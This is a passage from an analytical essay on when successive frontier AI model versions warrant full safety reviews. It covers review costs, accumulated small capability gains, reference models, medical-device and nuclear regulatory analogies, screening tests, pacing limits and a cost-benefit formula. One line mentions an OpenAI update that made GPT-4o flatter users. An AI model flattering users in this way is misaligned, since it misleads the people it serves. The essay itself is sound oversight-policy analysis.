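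A longer review doesn't always solve this, because the model may change during testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days, the version evaluators received may differ too much from the one the developer releases. A developer that updates its models continuously would have to freeze each candidate for a month or accept a review of a slightly older model.

Expensive reviews also give developers a reason to avoid triggering them. GovAI describes a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy. Crossing a capability threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. GovAI adds that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but relied on the exception for cases where competitors were ahead, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added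 a lot. A review costs much less than a pause, so the incentive to avoid one should be weaker. But a developer could still describe a gain as minor or decide that a model isn't "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. OpenAI's decision doesn't prove that it was trying to avoid work, and there is little direct evidence of such motives.

Developers could also change what they release. If every release needs a full review, a company can avoid four reviews by combining five small updates into one large one. This would make reviews harder, because developers who advance in small, planned steps face fewer unexpected jumps, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A rule that exempts small gains instead gives a company a reason to split one large update into five. A rule that applies only at release also makes it more attractive to keep using an unreviewed model inside the company.

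Reviews would cost small developers the most relative to their size. The illustrative $9 million a year is 18 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million. Small groups can struggle to afford even automated tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, but that some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. The EU's code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and ask the regulator for support. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so help with the cost of a review is easier to justify than an exemption from it.

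### How small is too small to review?

In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz concludes that "there has to be some threshold", since nobody would want a hypothetical Claude 4.0.1 to go through a full round of testing. Mowshowitz also thought it extremely unlikely that Opus 4.1 would cross an important new threshold, because Anthropic had only just strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4.

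The same post gives reasons to set the minimum carefully. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had run tests its rules didn't require, and found the criteria "a little loose" now that they had been applied to a real case. Opus 4.1 also seemed to be a bigger advance in practice than its scores suggested. The coding company Windsurf reported that Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by one standard deviation on a test of junior developers' work, about as much as Sonnet 4 had improved on Sonnet 3.7. Mowshowitz notes that early reactions to a new model are unreliable, and some users saw no difference. But if customers can find a large improvement where the developer sees an incremental one, a minimum based on the developer's own benchmarks may be too high.

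The argument for requiring a minimum size of improvement is convincing for full reviews, because some updates are so small that a month of expert work on them would be wasted. The argument is much weaker for automated tests. Running $10,000 worth of tests on each of Anthropic's ten models would cost $100,000 a year, about a ninth of the assumed staff cost of one full review.

Those tests are reusable only while they are still hard for models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the cost of writing questions the best models can't answer rises faster and faster as the models improve, and that questions also lose their usefulness when they leak into training data. The price of running a test therefore leaves out the growing expense of replacing it. The faster models improve, the sooner the test needs replacing, whether or not the developer reviews every version.

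Developers can reuse much of a full review in the next one. Under the EU's code, they needn't duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Descriptions of how an attack might happen rarely change between versions, and testers who have already designed and debugged an experiment can run it again much faster. If a repeat review took 5 business days instead of 20, one full review and nine repeats would take 65 business days instead of 200. Nobody seems to have published how much time repeat reviews save, and the saving would be smaller for expert testing, where people have to explore the new model's abilities afresh.

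Developers already do some of this testing, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, so requiring tests of every version would add less than the full cost of those tests. In both cases, however, Anthropic left out some or all of the expensive human testing. A rule that required only what companies already do voluntarily would cost them little, but it would mostly require automated tests.

The main argument for accepting the expense is that missing a dangerous version could cost far more. If a review costs $1 million and a catastrophe does a trillion dollars' worth of damage, the review pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. That seems achievable if the risk of a major outbreak is 0.3 per cent, the median forecast discussed earlier. A model that raised this risk by a twentieth would add 150 in a million, and a review would need to remove less than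 1 per cent of the increase. But a quarter of the forecasters put the original risk at 0.005 per cent or lower. In that case the same model would add at most 2.5 in a million, and the review would need to remove at least 40 per cent of the increase. The case for reviewing a small update therefore depends heavily on a probability that experts disagree about by a factor of hundreds.

This calculation also assumes that a developer can always hire more reviewers. If it has to take them from another model, it needs to compare how much good they would do on each. Suppose a major advance is 50 times as likely to be dangerous as a minor update. Moving reviewers from the advance to the update makes sense only if they improve the chance of catching a danger in the update by at least 50 times as much as they would have in the advance. The first day of testing the update could meet that standard if a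 twentieth day on the advance would add almost nothing, but a whole month of testing is much less likely to.

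## Can a rule catch accumulated small gains without reviewing every version?

Small updates can add up to a large gain. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, each scoring 1.4 points above the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The error interval around a leading model's score is usually 5 or 6 points wide, so at every release the developer can truthfully report that the new version scores within measurement error of the previous one. By the end of the year, the score has risen 14 points, about as much as the best models gain in a year. By the rough conversions in earlier sections, that equals a 33-fold increase in effective compute and a time horizon almost nine times as long.

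Small gains also added up across Anthropic's models in 2025. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4 scored 143.1 in May, Opus 4.1 scored 143.8 in August, Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September and Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November. Each model's error interval overlaps with that of the model before it, so consecutive models are hard to tell apart. But the difference over the full six months is clear, because the interval for Opus 4 ends at 145.1 and the one for Opus 4.5 starts at 146.6.

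### Which older model to compare with

Whether a rule catches this growth depends mainly on its reference model. Suppose that a gain of 5.5 points triggers a full review, which is roughly what Anthropic's old fourfold condition amounted to. The developer could compare each version with the previous release or with the last model that had a full review:

| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully reviewed model | Full review under the second rule |
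|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | No |
| 4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | No |

Under the first rule, the developer would do no full reviews all year. Under the second, it would do two, after the fourth and eighth releases. Every unreviewed model would then be at most 4.2 points above a reviewed one. Anthropic's current policy and the EU's code both leave room for a new model to become the reference without a full review.

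Measurement error matters less when the reference stays fixed, because the gain grows with each release and the error does not. If the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, a gain of 1.4 points can't be distinguished from zero, but a gain of 14 is clear. Mistakes still happen close to the trigger. A version that was really 7 points ahead would appear less than 5.5 points ahead about one time in six, and the developer would then catch it a release or two late.

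The developer also has to record its best estimate of each gain, even when the estimate is statistically insignificant. If it records "no significant change" after every release, the entries will add up to zero even if the model has improved. And it has to keep the last reviewed model available, because the tests from that review may have become too easy, and a fair comparison would then require running both models on harder ones.

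### What device and nuclear regulators do

Medical device law shows what can go wrong when the reference for comparison keeps changing. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the history of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial because it was substantially equivalent to earlier devices. Those devices had qualified by comparison with still earlier ones, and the full history included 95 devices over several decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of those designs because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when data showed that about one patient in eight needed a replacement within five years.

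The hip implant is only a partial parallel to AI, because its problem was not that it had become too capable. But in both cases, a chain of comparisons can hide missing evidence. Each manufacturer had to show that its device resembled a predecessor, without anyone having to show that the evidence for the first device still applied to the last.

A manufacturer that changes a device already on sale has to compare it with the version the FDA last cleared and consider recent changes together as well as one at a time. Several changes that each seem too small to matter can therefore require a new submission when combined.

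For devices that use AI, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, assesses their risks, and states how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission. A later device that uses this one as its predicate must be compared with the version from before any of the planned updates, so the point of comparison doesn't change with each update.

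A developer of general-purpose models could do something similar by publishing, with each full review, the tests it will run on later versions and the scores that would trigger the next review. That would have removed the doubt about Anthropic's late choice of an RNA measure for Opus 4.8. The plans suit medical devices better in one respect, because a manufacturer that retrains a program for reading X-rays knows roughly what the update will change, while a developer that trains a chatbot on more code may also make it better at hacking. An AI plan would therefore have to set limits on measured abilities, since a list of intended changes would leave too much out.

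Nuclear regulation addresses the size of an increase more directly. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of an American nuclear plant can make some changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until 1999, a change needed approval if it might raise the probability or consequences of an accident by any amount. That test resembled the strictest position on capability gains and, taken literally, covered trivial changes. The NRC replaced it with a test of whether the change causes "more than a minimal increase".

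Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed defines a "minimal" increase in the radiation dose people would receive in an accident as up to 10 per cent of the gap between the plant's current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 50 units and the limit is 100, one change may add 5 units, and the next may add only 4.5 because the gap has shrunk to 45. Although the allowance shrinks as the plant approaches the limit, each calculation starts from the current dose, so seven such changes can still use up more than half of the original gap. Operators must report the changes they make under the rule at least every two years, which gives the NRC a chance to notice the accumulated increase.

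The nuclear rule also requires approval for any change that could cause a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. An equivalent rule for AI would require a review when a model first completes a kind of attack that its predecessors couldn't, such as breaking out of a browser's sandbox, even if its average score has barely changed. This would help catch sudden jumps in ability that an allowance measured in points can miss.

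Nuclear engineers can calculate a dose and compare it with a legal limit in the same units. AI developers can't calculate the risk of a biological attack this way, so they would have to apply any percentage to a rough estimate of the distance to the limit.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A developer can also screen every version and keep the full review for those that fail. Vanschoren (2025) describes a detailed version of this approach in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. All models would first take low-cost general capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored below a set level and raised no red flags would generally need no more testing. Models that scored above that level, or were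 meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would take safety benchmarks for specific dangers.

Vanschoren designed the scheme to decide which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk, so it needs adjusting for successive versions of one model. Every new version of a leading model would exceed the minimum level, so the first stage would exempt none of them. A developer could instead set the level a certain number of points above the last fully reviewed model.

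The study's other main idea, a "dual trigger" that pairs capability tests with safety benchmarks, is easier to apply here. The two kinds of test miss different things. Opus 4.5's large general gain would have been a reason to run the human trial that found what its automated biology tests had missed. With the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, only a test of behaviour could have detected the problem. For this purpose, failing either kind of test has to be enough to trigger further work. If a version had to fail both, the rule would miss any problem that either test missed.

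Safety benchmarks are still much less developed than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren describes those for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and warns that fixed tests go out of date and that developers can game them. The study recommends that an expert group continuously review the tests, and suggests updating them every six months.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one and takes ten independent tests, luck alone would give it a higher score on at least one of them 1,023 times out of 1,024, ignoring ties. The EU's condition covers every relevant benchmark, so it needs a margin of error. Even if the developer set each margin so that an unchanged model failed each test only 5 per cent of the time, the model would fail at least one of the ten about 40 per cent of the time. A developer can reduce false alarms by repeating a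 failed test before starting a full review, since repeating a test takes far less work.

Repeating a screening test helps less with dangers that the test can't detect. If a test catches a danger half the time and its misses are random, the chance that it misses the danger in four successive versions is one in sixteen. But if the test misses a danger because it leaves out laboratory work, it will miss that danger in the next version too.

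Cheap tests are becoming more likely to miss gains that appear only when a model uses a lot of computation. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever did in training, and argues that this makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for. A cheap test limits computation almost by definition, so two versions could score the same on it and differ greatly for an attacker willing to use more. Running both versions at several levels of computation would show whether the newer one improves faster as computation increases, but not what happens beyond the highest level tested.

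A screening test therefore also needs scheduled full reviews. The schedule limits how long a blind spot can last, but how much capability builds up in that time depends on the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, a six-month interval allows a gain of 7 points, and if the pace doubled it would allow 14. A trigger measured in points instead requires more frequent reviews when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2025 rule sensibly combined the two by using whichever came first.

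### Limiting capability itself

In autumn 2026, several people proposed limiting general capability itself. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified level of capability. Under this kind of limit, nobody has to prove that a particular gain is dangerous. A fixed limit also covers accumulated small gains because it applies to a model's total capability, whether the model reached it in ten small steps or one big one.

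Pachocki proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. Developers would commit to staying above a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. If developers can't predict which abilities will appear, or may not be testing for them, a limit on general capability covers dangers that specific tests would miss.

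Because loss doesn't reflect later training, a cap on loss would slow progress only partly. If the trend that Ivanov found in open-weight models also holds for leading closed models, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and a model could still exceed a 5.5-point trigger in under ten months. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries a cap would lead developers to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan thinks a complete system of limits would have to address these drawbacks, but still wants to work with other developers on shared measures.

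Comparing loss across developers is another problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per piece and makes a simple comparison misleading. This seems fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for it, and it matters even less for reviews of new versions, where a developer compares its own models with each other. Mowshowitz similarly argues of the published figures that how loss changes within one family of models matters most at first.

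Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise two more serious objections on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The first is that developers could game the measure. A model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. The second is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so a developer that later broke or escaped it could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and an imperfect standard can be improved.

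Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments and outside testing with a limit on speed. Lifland (2026) quotes the main passages in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, which is earlier than most current rules require. It would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

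Whether a review rule catches accumulated gains depends on which model the new one is compared with. If it only has to be "significantly greater" than the previous model, a company could avoid every waiting period by improving in small steps. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) describes a more careful rule, which would cover a family of models as soon as any snapshot from its training was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Exempt models never complete a wait, so they can't become the reference, and small gains add up until they trigger the rule. A minimum capability level would exclude harmless models, and developers that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

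Even if the waiting period applied to every incremental improvement, it might not slow progress much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find a delay of about four months before superintelligence. Both calculations use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent models. Still, Gould and Bostock's explanation for the short delay is convincing. While a new model is held back, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

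Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version with each model that advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the promise almost indescribably inadequate. It would certainly slow AI down only a little, but two weeks is about as long as a set of expert tests takes, so Anthropic could use the time for a review.

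Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require a model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes something similar and calculates that, on Anthropic's index, the company's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. A rule that required review only at release would therefore have left a gain unreviewed that was almost as large as the 5.5-point trigger allows. Public use would reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss, but it would also expose the public to them. That exposure outweighs the benefit if Anthropic or OpenAI is holding the model back because of its cyber skills.

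Another approach is to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research, which doesn't require measuring capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their computing power, publish the breakdown about every two weeks and let an outside auditor verify it. Companies would then cut the share spent on capability research, for example from about two-thirds to a fifth. This would slow large and small gains alike. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. However, someone would have to decide which work counts as capability research, and Dean and Larsen admit that the term is hard to define crisply.

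elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. But a cap can't tell a developer which version to examine. It reduces the number of reviews needed each year by slowing the gains that trigger them, and leaves more time for each one.

### When a full review is worth its cost

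A developer that can't review everything could do a full review whenever

P × d × H > C,

where P is the probability that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold since the last full review, d is the probability that a new review would detect this, H is the harm that acting on the result would avert, and C is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Suppose a review costs $1 million and detects a crossing half the time. Suppose also that an undetected crossing would bring a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe that better safeguards would have prevented, so H is $100 million. The review is then worth doing when P is above $1 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 million), or 2 per cent.

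P depends on how far the last reviewed model was from the threshold and how much the model has improved since. Let D be the estimated distance in ECI points, σ the standard error of that estimate, and g the total gain since the last full review. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and the last review was right that the model had not yet crossed the threshold, then

P = [Φ((g − D)/σ) − Φ(−D/σ)] / [1 − Φ(−D/σ)],

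where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ at 3 points and releases that each gain 1.4 points, the results are:

| Distance at last full review | P after 1 release | P after 3 | P after 5 | P after 10 | First release worth a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 4.1% | 26% | 62% | over 99% | 1st |
| 9 points | 0.4% | 5.4% | 25% | 95% | 3rd |
| 12 points | 0.02% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 75% | 5th |
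| 20 points | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2.3% | 10th |

The table shows that the same small update justifies a full review at 6 points from the threshold but falls far short of justifying one at 12. With a moving reference, a developer that started 12 points away would treat each version as no closer than the last and calculate a 0.02 per cent chance at every release, while the real chance rose to 75 per cent by the tenth.

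With these figures, the rule lets the developer skip a full review until the model's total gain reaches its estimated distance from the threshold minus 6 points, which is about two standard errors. A model 12 points from the threshold can gain nearly 6 points before a full review, and a model 6 points away can gain almost nothing. This is safer than copying the nuclear rule and allowing a fixed percentage of the remaining distance, because a percentage doesn't account for uncertainty about where the threshold is.

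A single large gain can use up the whole allowance. Mythos Preview gained roughly 8 points on Anthropic's index. If a model 12 points below the threshold gained that much in one release, P would be about 9 per cent and a full review would be worth doing immediately. If the model started 20 points below, the same gain would leave P at about 0.003 per cent.

People disagree greatly about H, but in this example the disagreement has a limited effect on timing. For the model that starts 12 points away, making the harm ten times larger moves the review from the fifth release to the third, and making it ten times smaller moves it to the seventh. Changing the cost of the review by the same factors has the same effect in reverse. Uncertainty about the distance matters more, since raising σ from 3 points to 5 moves the review from the fifth release to the second.

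Screening is worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than a full review. Suppose a screening test costs $10,000, catches half of the dangerous versions and wrongly sends 1 per cent of safe ones to a full review. False alarms add another $10,000 on average. The full review would confirm only half of the dangerous versions it receives, so the combined chance of detection is 25 per cent, and screening is worth its cost when P is above 0.08 per cent. For a single release 12 points from the threshold, P is below even that. But if σ were 4 points instead of 3, P would be about 15 times as high, at 0.27 per cent, and screening would easily be worthwhile. Very small probabilities depend almost entirely on the assumed uncertainty, so it makes sense to screen every version rather than trust the calculation.

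The largest source of uncertainty is where dangerous thresholds fall on the ECI. General scores only loosely predict differences in dangerous skills between neighbouring versions, so σ has to include that prediction error as well as ordinary measurement error. A developer could use a separate scale for each danger, such as Epoch's cyber index, and do a full review of that danger alone when its allowance ran out. Changes in tools, safeguards or behaviour need their own triggers, because they can raise the risk while g stays at zero.

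The formula also undervalues full reviews because it counts only the dangers they catch. A review that finds no danger still gives the developer a better estimate of the model's distance to the threshold. If the review reduced σ from 5 points to 3 for a model 12 points from the threshold, the next full review could safely wait until the fifth release instead of the second.
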